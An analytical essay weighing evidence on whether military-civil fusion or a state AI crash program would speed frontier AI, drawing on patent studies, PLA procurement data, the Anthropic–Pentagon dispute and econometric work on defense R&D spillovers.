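# Does State-Directed Military-Civil Integration Speed Frontier AI Progress? The Evidence

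## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Civil-military integration is the degree to which a country's defense and commercial sectors share research, technology, facilities and money. China's leaders have made increasing this integration a national strategy, which they call military-civil fusion, and much writing about AI competition assumes that such a strategy works. The strong claim is that a state will develop advanced AI much sooner if it fuses its military and civilian technology sectors, or launches a national AI project, than if it leaves the work to private firms.

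American officials tend to put the claim in terms of the atomic bomb. A congressional advisory commission proposed "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the current race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) quotes both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The administration says on the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page that the country is in a race and intends to win it. For China, the evidence usually cited is the government's plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that the plan comes up in nearly every congressional briefing on the subject, though Lin's own topic is the brutal competition among Chinese AI firms, a rival explanation for the same progress.

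If the claim holds, forecasters should move their predicted dates much earlier when they learn of a state mobilization (a government-led crash program that directs money, computing power, energy and people toward one technology).

### Three outcomes under one name

Much of the evidence offered for the claim is about other questions, often how fast armed forces adopt existing AI. Farrow, in *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, argues that fusion lets Beijing turn its investment in advanced technology into military applications rapidly and efficiently. Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul make a similar case about AI and autonomous systems in an article summarized by CSET as *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025). They may well be right, but who builds the best model is a separate question. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found military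 researchers training domestic systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in a report AsiaOne ran as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This is also adoption, and though such copying can narrow a gap, it depends on someone else having built the stronger model first.

Frontier AI progress also gets confused with commercial innovation in general. Defense research can produce spillovers, which are benefits to firms, sectors or countries other than the one that paid for it. Economists look for spillovers in patents, private research budgets and productivity, and most statistical work on defense research measures outcomes like these. But a country could double its patents in radar and batteries without any AI model getting better.

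Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work to surpass them. The quantity to estimate is the speed-up, the number of months by which a given AI capability arrives earlier than it would have without the state's action. A state program might help a country that trails the leader get a capability sooner without changing the date at which anyone in the world first has it. For example, cutting that country's lag from twelve months to six would change the race considerably without advancing the frontier.

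### What goes into frontier progress

Frontier AI progress depends on computing power, algorithms, data and skilled people. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest of these to count. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, so their effect multiplies that of hardware. A laboratory with twice the operations and methods twice as efficient trains as if it had four times the operations. Data determines what a model can learn, and it now includes graded practice tasks as well as text. Skilled people find better algorithms, but they need computing power to run experiments, so doubling the staff without adding chips produces much less than double the progress.

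Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the leading developer's effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year. If a state multiplies it once by a factor *k*, a capability that depends on effective compute alone arrives log *k* / log *g* years earlier. With *g* = 3 and *k* = 2, that is 0.63 years, or between seven and eight months. If setting up the program halts work for six months, less than two months of the gain remain. With *g* = 10, the same doubling saves less than four months before any delay, so a one-time addition helps less when a field is already moving faster. These values are made up, and real progress has other bottlenecks, but a single act of pooling still saves only a fixed number of months, and the lead keeps growing only if the program causes a lasting rise in *g*.

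### How a state could help, and how it could hurt

A government has several ways to add to these inputs.

- Money: grants, loans and equity pay for chips and salaries. China's guidance funds, which take stakes in firms to serve industrial policy, are one channel. Announcements are a poor guide to its size. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told the US-China commission that the sums announced for fusion funds do not necessarily match the sums invested.
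- Guaranteed demand: with a multiyear contract in hand, a firm can borrow and build before it has enough commercial customers.
- Data: governments hold medical, administrative, surveillance and military records that no firm can buy. Kania counts data among the enablers of fusion, next to equipment, capital and personnel.
- Priority access to chips and power: a government can put one buyer at the head of the queue or clear the way for construction. Some of this help already reaches private firms without any national project. Washington moved to speed up federal permits for data centers in July 2025, and the president backed their rapid expansion again in September 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).
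- Pooling: a government could combine the chips and staff that rival companies now hold separately and put them behind one training run. Competitors are unlikely to do this of their own accord, and it is where a national project would differ most from ordinary industrial policy.

The same program can also slow progress. Public spending can displace private spending on the same activity, which economists call crowding out, or raise it, which they call crowding in. Few people know how to train a frontier model, so a state that hires them mostly takes them from firms where they were already doing that work. Secrecy rules keep out researchers who cannot get a clearance and slow the spread of methods between groups.

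Officials may also choose badly, or choose firms whose main skill is winning public money. In an earlier essay for The Strategy Bridge, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, Kania worried that some Chinese companies might take up the fusion label for the resources, and that the surge of funding could worsen corruption in the defense sector. Reorganization also takes time, as the arithmetic above suggests. Finally, merging projects removes the competition that exposes mistakes. When several firms work separately, a wrong technical bet hurts one of them, and the others' results show that it was wrong.

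These drawbacks probably matter less for a follower than for a leader. A follower can see which methods worked elsewhere, so its officials are less likely to back the wrong one, and it loses less by ending parallel attempts. Evidence that state direction helped a country catch up is therefore only weak evidence that it would help a country pull ahead.

### China's fusion policy

China has made the longest-running deliberate attempt to join the military and civilian sectors. When Deng Xiaoping called for civil-military integration from 1978, Kania writes in the Strategy Bridge essay, the aim was mainly to turn military resources toward a civilian economy that Mao's policies had wrecked. As the economy grew, later leaders also wanted technology to flow from the civilian sector to the military, which is the direction that now worries Washington. Chinese defense academics looked to the United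 States for models, and still cite a mid-1990s report on the subject from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

Hu Jintao's report to the 2007 Party Congress was the first authoritative use of the phrase "military-civil fusion", according to CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*. Under Xi Jinping, it became a national strategy in 2015. A central commission headed by Xi was set up to run it in January 2017, and that August a plan for fusion in science and technology listed AI, biology and quantum technology among its priorities. English-language readers can easily miss the change because official translations often render both the older and the newer Chinese phrase as "civil-military integration".

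*National Strategic Integration* (Cheung, 2023) reports that Chinese authorities censored the term "military-civil fusion" in 2019 after mounting foreign criticism. The premier's annual report to the legislature had included the term since 2014 but omitted it in 2020, as Ho noted at the time in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* At least 18 listed companies with money from the national fusion investment fund also obscured the fund's name in their shareholder reports, according to The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024).

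The policy continued under a new name, "national strategic integration", which Cheung describes as a bigger and bolder effort to join the economic, technological and security systems. Xi suggested the idea in 2017, and from then until 2021 the major Chinese outlets that Cheung searched mentioned it fewer than 20 times a year on average. In the first nine months of 2023, after Xi spoke about it to military delegates, they mentioned it 127 times. IGCC (2025), a report from the institute that Cheung directs, still treats it as the approach guiding the convergence of the civilian and military systems.

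This history makes the Chinese evidence harder to interpret. A researcher who dates the policy by its name would conclude that it faded in 2019, when officials had only stopped advertising it. It is also unclear how much fusion took place. Kania said in 2023 that the agenda remained "incomplete and aspirational", with only a limited share of technology companies actively engaged with the military. So a finding that fusion policy had little effect could mean either that integration does little for innovation or that little integration happened. The policy's aims were also never mainly about frontier AI. Cheung puts strategic deterrence and preparation for war at the center of the newer policy, with AI as one item in a long list of technologies.

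### Four ways to look for an effect

Governments favor strong firms and promising fields when they hand out money, so a plain comparison of funded and unfunded firms mixes the effect of the money with whatever attracted it. The studies in later sections use four designs to get around this.

To use an instrumental variable, researchers look for an outside event that changes state spending and affects the outcome only through that spending. Suppose a war abroad leads a government to spend 10 percent more on radar research, for reasons unrelated to radar's technical prospects, and private radar research then rises by 4 percent. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 percent change in another, is 4 divided by 10, or 0.4. The estimate is invalid if the war also affected private research in another way, such as by raising commercial demand for radar.

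Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Say a city opens a fusion zone and its firms go from 100 patents a year to 130, while firms in a similar city without a zone go from 90 to 110. The first city gained 30 and the second 20, so the estimated effect is 10. This assumes that the two cities would have gained equally without the zone. The estimate is also too high if the zone drew inventors from the other city, because it counts relocated patents as new ones.

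Regression discontinuity needs a cutoff, such as a rule that an agency funds every grant application scoring 70 or more. Firms that scored 69 and 70 are nearly alike except for the money, so a jump in later results at the cutoff is good evidence that the money caused it. But the estimate holds only for firms near the cutoff, and frontier AI is the work of a few exceptional firms that would score well above almost any cutoff.

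Case comparison relies on historical records instead of statistics. A historian might compare two countries that tried to build the same jet engine, one through a single state bureau and the other through three competing firms, to see which decisions saved or lost time. This is the only one of these designs that can cover a whole crash program. Its weaknesses are that the two countries differ in many other ways and that historians write more about famous successes.

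### Why nobody can observe the thing itself

No government is publicly known to have run a state mobilization for frontier AI. The closest American effort, the Genesis Mission of November 2025, brings 15 federal agencies together with industry, universities and the national laboratories, but the White House says its purpose is to use AI to solve scientific problems. President Trump has also announced in a post a body to coordinate among AI companies, the government, consumers and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. As announced, neither would merge the companies' chips and staff into one project.

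Even if a government started such a program tomorrow, we could not observe the speed-up directly, because we would not know when the same capability would have arrived without the program. Governments are also most likely to mobilize when a breakthrough already looks close, so a quick success afterwards would be weak evidence that the program sped it up. Secrecy might even hide the success.

The remaining estimates come from smaller interventions and from other technologies, and in both cases the difference in scale is a problem. An elasticity estimated from budget changes of 5 or 10 percent is little help in predicting the effect of a program that increases spending several-fold in two years, because chip factories, power plants and the number of experienced researchers cannot grow nearly as fast.

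## How integrated the defense and commercial sectors are in the United States and China

Estimating how civil-military integration affects AI requires knowing how integrated each country is. The United States scores nearly three times as high as China on a measure of integration that Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, built in 2025. People in Washington mostly assume that China is more integrated.

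### Ding's measure

Ding looks at four channels through which the defense and commercial sectors can share resources: research, technology and know-how, facilities, and finance. The sectors share research when, for example, a defense ministry pays a university laboratory whose published results any company can read. They share technology and know-how when an engineer who learned the trade on military radar designs a commercial one, or when a defense contractor licenses a civilian firm's software. Shared facilities include shipyards, test ranges and computing centers that serve both military and civilian customers. Finance includes private investment in defense firms and defense funding for commercial ones.

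It makes sense to score these channels separately, because a country can be highly integrated through one and barely integrated through another. China's state shipyards build both container ships and warships, yet a software startup in Hangzhou may still find it very hard to sell to the navy.

Ding checks the measure against the Soviet Union, whose enormous military research effort did little for its civilian economy. In 1971 Leonid Brezhnev told the Communist Party's congress that 42 percent of the defense industry's output went to civilian uses. That figure counts products, so it rises when a missile plant also makes refrigerators, even if no outside firm learns anything from the plant. According to a study cited in *Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022), Soviet tradition kept military and civilian research apart and treated civilian uses of military work as lucky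 accidents. A sound measure of integration must therefore give the Soviet Union a low score despite the 42 percent. Counting products could also overstate integration in China, where state defense conglomerates sell many civilian goods.

One of Ding's indicators is a count of firms. About 22,000 private Chinese firms hold licenses for defense work, while nearly 60,000 companies supply the American military. The Chinese number probably overstates how many firms take part, because a licensed firm may never win a contract. But the Pentagon spends far more than the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so it would have more suppliers even if both markets were equally open. Ding also compares how often the two militaries use competitive bidding. This is a more direct measure of openness, since outsiders can win only the contracts that are open to competition.

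Some of the indicators are several years old, and Beijing stopped advertising fusion in 2019, which has probably made newer ones harder to find. If private firms have moved into Chinese defense work since then, the gap is smaller than the score indicates. Any composite score also depends on which indicators it includes and how they are weighted. The ranking is therefore easier to trust than the ratio. Ding's score measures only how integrated the sectors are. Other researchers have statistically tested how the fusion policy affected the firms it reached.

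### The opposite view

American officials have long described China as more integrated than the United States. In January 2020, then Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned a Silicon Valley business group about China's military-civil fusion policy (CNAS 2021). The Pentagon publishes a list of Chinese companies that it accuses of supporting the policy, and last updated it on June 8, 2026, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' page *Military-civil fusion*. An essay in War on the Rocks calls the Chinese strategy unique in scale and scope, and contrasts it with an American system in which private companies participate voluntarily.

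Most of this is about what Beijing intends and what powers it holds, whereas Ding tries to measure what actually passes between the sectors. Both sides could be right, because a government's power to order a company to hand over its technology is a kind of integration that will not appear in supplier counts until officials use it. They might do so only in a war or a crash program. This is probably the best reason to distrust a low Chinese score. But if officials had been using such powers widely since fusion became a national strategy, the indicators should show more integration.

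Kania (2023), in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, takes a position between the two, doubting that China would achieve the seamless integration its leaders want but arguing that the policy could matter a good deal in newer fields such as space, robotics and AI. Some of Ding's indicators also predate the Central Science and Technology Commission, which Beijing set up in 2023 and which IGCC treats as a tightening of the leadership's command over research.

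### Patents that cross between the sectors

Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so researchers can use citations to track technology moving between the defense and commercial sectors. A civilian patent that cites a military one may reflect a transfer of knowledge, but citations are a noisy measure. Caviggioli and colleagues mention a survey of inventors in which only about half of the links implied by citations were real transfers of knowledge. Citations also miss inventions that governments keep secret.

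Scholars have generally expected military technology to spread poorly because of secrecy rules, export controls, product cycles that last decades and customers who dictate the specifications. Schmid (2017) tested this in *The Diffusion of Military Technology* using 17,735 patent families (sets of filings that cover the same invention) from the 35 organizations that filed the most military patents between 2006 and 2010. Of these families, 2,112 covered military technology. After adjusting for how broad each invention was, how crowded its field was and in how many countries its owner sought protection, Schmid found that military patents drew about 3 percent fewer later citations than civilian ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the American patents, the gap grew to about 10 percent but was still not statistically significant. Patents held by government agencies spread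 about as well as those held by firms.

Schmid suggests that military money often goes into general-purpose technologies, like computers and semiconductors, which spread despite the barriers because they have so many uses. That may be true, but the study is weaker evidence about integration than it first appears. Schmid counted every later citation, including those from other military patents, so a missile patent cited often by other missile designers would look well diffused. The civilian patents in the comparison also came from organizations such as Boeing that already work for the military, so the study doesn't show how an army laboratory compares with a consumer software company.

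Caviggioli and colleagues measured only the flow from military to civilian use. They studied 63,615 families of military inventions filed between 2002 and 2012, and called an invention dual-use (having both military and civilian applications) if at least one later civilian patent cited it. Forty-two percent qualified, which matches Brezhnev's number only by coincidence. The share was 64.7 percent for inventions first filed in the United States and 5 percent for those first filed at the Russian patent office. The low Russian share fits the Soviet history, although inventors elsewhere may simply read fewer Russian patents. About a quarter of the inventions qualified in the field that includes weapons and ammunition, compared with 64 percent in electrical engineering.

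The study cannot rank China because it excludes the Chinese patent office, where sorting out which companies were military, and who owned them, would have added too much noise to the data. It does give a rough estimate of how quickly military inventions reach civilian use. Among those that civilian patents cited, the first such citation came on average 1,309 days, or about three and a half years, after the original filing. Companies may use an idea well before a patent cites it. But leading AI developers now release new models several times a year, so a military advance that took even half that long to reach them would be several model generations old.

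Raymond Wang's *Guns and butter* (2025) includes China. It traces citations to and from 116,097 active defense patents published between 2012 and 2022. When a defense patent cites a civilian one, Wang counts that as technology moving into defense ("spin-on"), and when a later civilian patent cites a defense one, as technology moving out ("spin-off"). Wang kept only the links between organizations in the same country, to measure how well each country's sectors draw on each other's technology. Wang finds that China generates these flows at scale but inefficiently. Wang expects the American advantage to last if current trends continue, especially the American defense sector's ability to draw on advanced civilian technology, and thinks that claims of an "authoritarian advantage" for China need qualifying.

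Wang's result agrees with Ding's, but Ding's paper reports Wang's spin-on and spin-off figures, so the two are not independent. Patents are also a poor record of frontier AI. Laboratories publish many of their methods as papers and keep others secret, and much of what separates a leading model from a weaker one is engineering that nobody patents. These studies are better evidence about how the two systems work in general than about AI.

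### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

Procurement records cover AI directly and are more recent than most of the other evidence. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Their definition of AI-related is broad and includes drones, virtual reality and logistics software as well as language models. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per notice.

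McFaul and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations with at least two contracts were companies that declare no state ownership, which they call nontraditional vendors. Most of the money, however, went to other organizations. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010. The one that won the most contracts, 20, was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech recognition company iFlytek.

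| Repeat winners, 2023–2024 | Total value of contracts | Average contract | Share of recorded bids won |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

Among contracts whose notices give a value, state-owned enterprises received more than 60 percent of the money that went to repeat winners, and nontraditional vendors received about a quarter. China Electronics Technology Group, a state conglomerate that makes military radar among other products, won 90 contracts. Private firms are therefore most of the Chinese military's AI suppliers but do not receive most of the spending, so the common summary that they now supply most of its AI is only partly right.

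The similar success rates in the last column are weak evidence of fair competition. McFaul and colleagues cautiously read them as a challenge to the idea that state firms face little competition. But each notice names only the three most competitive bidders, so a company that came fourth every time would not appear. The rates also cover only organizations that had won at least twice, which leaves out those that gave up before then.

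The dataset also contains no classified contracts, and a company that mentions no state owner on its website may still have one. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion policy produced the pattern, and they list ordinary reasons for a company to bid. A small public contract can lead to invitation-only work with better margins than civilian sales, and registered military suppliers can get subsidies.

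The sums are very small compared with the cost of frontier AI. Even if the true total, including classified work, were ten times the published one, it would be less than $3 billion a year, spread over drones, sensors and office software. Alibaba alone pledged in February 2025 to spend about $53 billion over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure.

### What the army is asking for

CSET's follow-up, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines PLA requests for AI-related proposals instead of awards. It covers more than 9,000 requests from the same two years, none of them for a major weapons system. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to forecast world events from news and social media, or for tools to make and detect deepfakes.

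Most of the requests carried small budgets, and many gave the winner only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experimentation and quick prototyping. They think the documents were so specific because the army wanted to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defense industry, whose big conglomerates have struggled with this kind of technology. A vendor with a few months and a small budget will adapt an existing model rather than train a frontier model.

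The existing model is often DeepSeek's. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period for tools built on the company's models, and private companies had won most of the contracts. (Sunny Cheung, of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, is a different person from Tai Ming Cheung, who writes on national strategic integration.) That is few compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the platform posts every day.

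Reuters saw the Jamestown work early but could not verify all of the tenders (Taipei Times, 2025). Reuters itself found about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated bodies that named DeepSeek that year (Taiwan News, 2025). The two counts may rest on different searches. Either way, PLA-affiliated bodies are clearly seeking to use DeepSeek, though the number of tenders is modest.

The army's experts disagree about how useful the models are. Cheung and Lau cite some military researchers who praise DeepSeek for running on less advanced Chinese chips, and others who found that the compact version sometimes assigned targets too aggressively while the larger one was too big for small drones.

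### Which way the technology flows

In all of these procurement records, AI moves from companies to the military. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes the PLA adopting commercial models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. But for integration to speed up frontier progress, companies would have to get something from the military that they could not get elsewhere.

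Procurement notices are unlikely to reveal whether the Chinese military quietly gives companies access to computing clusters. They do show military demand for Chinese chips, which is one possible way the military could speed AI progress. According to Cheung and Lau, the private company Shanxi 100 Trust has sold the PLA and other defense bodies tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars) of AI hardware, built mainly on Huawei processors. Steady military orders could help Huawei improve its chips, which would later benefit Chinese AI laboratories, but orders of this size would have a very small effect. Changing what Huawei can make would take far larger orders, probably from state bodies well beyond the army.

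More technology used to flow from the US defense sector to commercial industry, and the computer and semiconductor industries both relied on military funding as they developed. In AI, commercial companies are now ahead, and the Pentagon buys from them.

### American laboratories and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). The Pentagon's AI office announced that month that it had made awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At its full value, one such award is worth more than a third of all the Chinese contracts in CSET's dataset combined. This comparison favors the American side, since the Pentagon may spend less than the full amount and the Chinese figure omits secret work, but it is consistent with Ding's ranking. In the United States, the military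 deals directly with the companies that build the most capable models, and smaller firms can work with it through programs such as the Air Force research grants that economists have used as a natural experiment.

The Pentagon is a minor customer of these laboratories, and its contracts still matter little to the pace of frontier work. The four contracts' ceilings total $800 million, while the largest American technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and equipment.

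A laboratory can also turn down the Defense Department, as Anthropic did. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. This chronology comes from the court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

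Anthropic sued over two Pentagon designations made under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August 2026 a federal judge in California blocked one as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,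 thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute shows that a high integration score can coexist with considerable friction. American integration depends on companies agreeing to take part, and a frontier company has enough other customers to refuse. The panel's ruling gives officials a way to penalize refusal, but it covers only what the Pentagon and its contractors put into the department's systems. It gives officials no control over which models Anthropic trains or how it uses its computing power, and a national project would need that control.

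## Defense research spending, private research and productivity

Governments influence private research mostly by funding it, and defense ministries are among the largest funders. In 2016 defense accounted for 57 percent of the research that the American government funded. Economists therefore have a long record of what firms did after defense research budgets rose or fell. They find fairly consistently that firms spend more of their own money on research in the few years after a rise, but they disagree about whether the economy as a whole becomes more productive.

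### Private research after defense budgets rise

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) found that government-funded research crowds in private research. When government-funded research in an industry rises by 10 percent, the research that firms there pay for themselves rises by 5 to 6 percent. They first circulated the study as a working paper in 2019, and the detailed estimates below come from its 2020 revision.

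Moretti and colleagues used two datasets. One covers 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009. The other follows about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015 and records which received defense subsidies. Both count only research that firms fund themselves as private, so a government contract cannot inflate the result directly. The study compared each year's private research with government funding the year before.

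Because governments choose which industries to fund, Moretti and colleagues used an instrumental variable they call predicted defense research. They divided each country's total defense research budget for the year among industries in the proportions seen a year earlier in the United States and France, giving more weight to whichever of the two had patents more like that country's own.

Suppose a terrorist attack leads a country to add $1 billion to its defense research budget, and aerospace usually gets 40 percent of such money while textiles get almost none. The predicted increase is $400 million for aerospace and about zero for textiles, however officials actually divide the money. If private aerospace research then grows faster than private textile research, the defense budget is a likely cause.

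Moretti and colleagues tested whether firms were responding to the prospect of bigger orders. They looked at military spending that pays for no research, such as equipment purchases and soldiers' wages, and found that it did not predict private research. This makes that explanation less likely, though they concede that they cannot completely rule out an effect from expected sales.

The preferred elasticity is 0.518, with a margin of error from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so "5 to 6 percent" sounds more precise than it is. For individual French firms the elasticity is only 0.119 and barely distinguishable from zero. One possible reason for the gap is that a subsidy to one firm also prompts its rivals to do more research, which shows up in industry totals but not in the subsidized firm's accounts.

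Moretti and colleagues also convert the elasticity into dollars. At the average values in the OECD data, $1 of extra government funding brings $6 of extra private research. The figure is this high because private research in the sample is about 12 times as large as government-funded research, so a 0.5 percent rise in private research is about six times as much money as a 1 percent rise in government funding. In the American aerospace industry in 2002, the government funded $4.3 billion of research and companies funded $5.3 billion, so the same elasticity implies only 64 cents of extra private research per public dollar. The French firm estimate implies 85 cents per euro.

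### Why firms might spend more, or just pay more

Moretti and colleagues give three reasons why public research funding could increase private research spending. A laboratory or team built for a government project can also serve commercial projects, some of which would not be profitable otherwise. A subsidy can help a firm that has trouble borrowing for risky research. What one firm learns can also help others in its industry.

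The main argument for the opposite result, made by the economist Austan Goolsbee in 1998, is that government research money may mainly raise the pay of scientists and engineers, because a country cannot quickly train more of them. Measured research spending then rises, but the amount of research barely changes, and private projects lose staff to public ones.

Moretti and colleagues tested this with data on headcounts and salaries. Where government funding rose, the number of research workers rose much more than their average pay, which suggests that people moved in from other industries or countries. But these are simple correlations, and when the researchers applied their instrument to the OECD data, the estimates became too imprecise to support a conclusion.

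Goolsbee's argument probably applies more strongly to frontier AI, where experienced researchers and advanced chips are both scarce, than to an industry like aircraft, which can recruit engineers from car companies. If a government buys more chips this year, much of the effect is higher prices or longer waits for other buyers. Spending on AI research could then rise substantially with little increase in the computing power or talent used.

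### Spillovers to other countries

In a race between countries, it matters whether one country's research spending also benefits its rivals. Moretti and colleagues found that when a government spent more on research in an industry, firms in the same industry in other countries also spent more on research. For example, more American defense spending on chemical research would raise private chemical research in Germany as well as in the United States.

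The size of the effect depends on which foreign countries get the most weight. The elasticity is about 0.15 when the weight goes to countries with similar incomes and about 0.9 when it goes to countries with similar patents. Both figures measure the response to growth in the whole pool of foreign government funding, so they do not mean that a dollar of American government funding has nearly as much effect in Germany as at home. Private research abroad had no such effect, and in some estimates it discouraged research at home. Moretti and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because public funding comes with a requirement to publish or goes to more basic research.

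This evidence is weaker than that for their main result because they had an instrument for domestic funding but not for foreign funding, which they assumed to be independent of what firms at home were doing. They also found that foreign research is associated with faster productivity growth at home, but domestic and foreign research rise and fall together so closely that in at least one of these estimates the domestic effect nearly disappears.

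The OECD data does not include China, and most of the countries in it trade freely with one another. If the effect extended to China, an American AI program would lead Chinese companies to do more AI research. The two countries work on very similar AI technology, and the largest estimate of the effect is the one based on technological similarity. Secrecy and export controls would limit this, but secrecy would also keep other American laboratories from benefiting.

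### From research spending to productivity

More research spending is useful only if it produces results. Economists usually look for those results in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labor and capital do not explain. This at least measures output rather than research effort.

Moretti and colleagues found that defense research raises productivity, but only slightly. If an industry's predicted defense research rises permanently by one percentage point of its value added, its annual productivity growth rises from 0.98 to 1.06 percent. That is a large increase in spending, since American defense research averaged only about half a percent of value added in their data. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American defense research rose from 0.45 to 0.60 percent of GDP in three years. They estimate that this raised annual productivity growth by about 0.005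 percentage points, on a base of 0.4 percent.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) used a different method in *The Returns to Government R&D*, last revised in December 2025, and got a different result. The paper uses American data from 1948 to 2021 and examines the research budgets of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Fieldhouse and Mertens read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each large change to these budgets between 1947 and 2019. They counted a change as large if it was a rise of at least 5 percent or a cut of at least 2.5 percent after inflation.

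They classified 257 changes in this way and set aside 46 that looked like responses to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages. The rest had longer-term motives, like closing the missile gap with the Soviet Union or reducing deaths from cancer. They dated each change by when Congress approved the money, because firms can prepare long before an agency spends it, and tracked the economy for the next 15 years.

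After an increase in nondefense research funding, productivity changes little for several years. It then rises gradually, and the gain is statistically significant from about 8 to 15 years after the budget change. If the increase adds 1 percent to the government's stock of research (all past research spending, less depreciation), business productivity eventually rises about 0.2 percent. Some of this gain comes from roads, schools and power systems that states and cities build in the same period. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtract that part and estimate a return of 140 to 210 percent, meaning each extra dollar of nondefense research capital adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output every year.

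The nondefense result is almost the same when all 257 funding changes are included, so it does not depend on how Fieldhouse and Mertens judged Congress's motives. It is less precise without the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the Cold War and the space race produced some of the largest budget swings.

### The defense results

Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish whether defense research raises or lowers productivity in the long run. Their estimates of the elasticity of productivity with respect to defense research range from −0.13 to 0.20, and none is distinguishable from zero. For nondefense research, nearly all of their estimates are about 0.1. In their main specification, productivity is higher between two and eight years after an increase in defense research and then falls back.

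Private research follows a similar path. For each extra dollar of defense research capital, private research capital rises by as much as 85 cents after about five years. In the longer run, it falls to as much as 88 cents below what it would otherwise have been. Defense funding also falls in later years, so part of this decline may be contractors shrinking after a buildup. For each extra dollar of nondefense research capital, the rise in private research capital is smaller, at most 20 cents.

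Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest several reasons why defense research might do less for productivity:

- Defense money mostly pays for development, which means turning existing knowledge into working products. At the peak, as much as 66 cents of each extra defense dollar goes there. Nondefense increases put more into basic research, up to 32 cents per dollar, and keep that funding up for longer. Basic research tends to benefit more people outside the project.
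- Much military research is secret. In an article for the Dallas Fed, Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, point out that classification impedes spillovers deliberately, to preserve military superiority.
- The benefits may simply take more than 15 years to appear, in which case their data would be too short to detect them reliably.

The emphasis on development is probably less of a drawback for frontier AI than for the wider economy, because much of the work of building a frontier model is development, such as designing training runs and getting huge clusters to work reliably. A defense program that funded this work would be supporting roughly the right activity, even if little of the knowledge reached other industries. Secrecy is a more serious problem because it slows the spread of methods between laboratories.

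### Two other long-run studies

Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, are more positive about military spending. They used 125 years of American data, beginning in 1890, to study the effects of unexpected news of military buildups. Productivity, innovation, consumption and private investment all fall in the first years, then recover and keep rising. They find that an extra dollar of military spending adds about a dollar to GDP in the short run and considerably more later. Economics Observatory's *Can defence spending boost growth and productivity in the UK?* reports that the effect exceeds one for one after six years and doubles after 15.

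They attribute the long-run gain to research. Public research is the only category of government spending that is still clearly higher ten years after the news. When they isolate increases in public research, the effects on productivity are larger and last longer than those of military spending in general.

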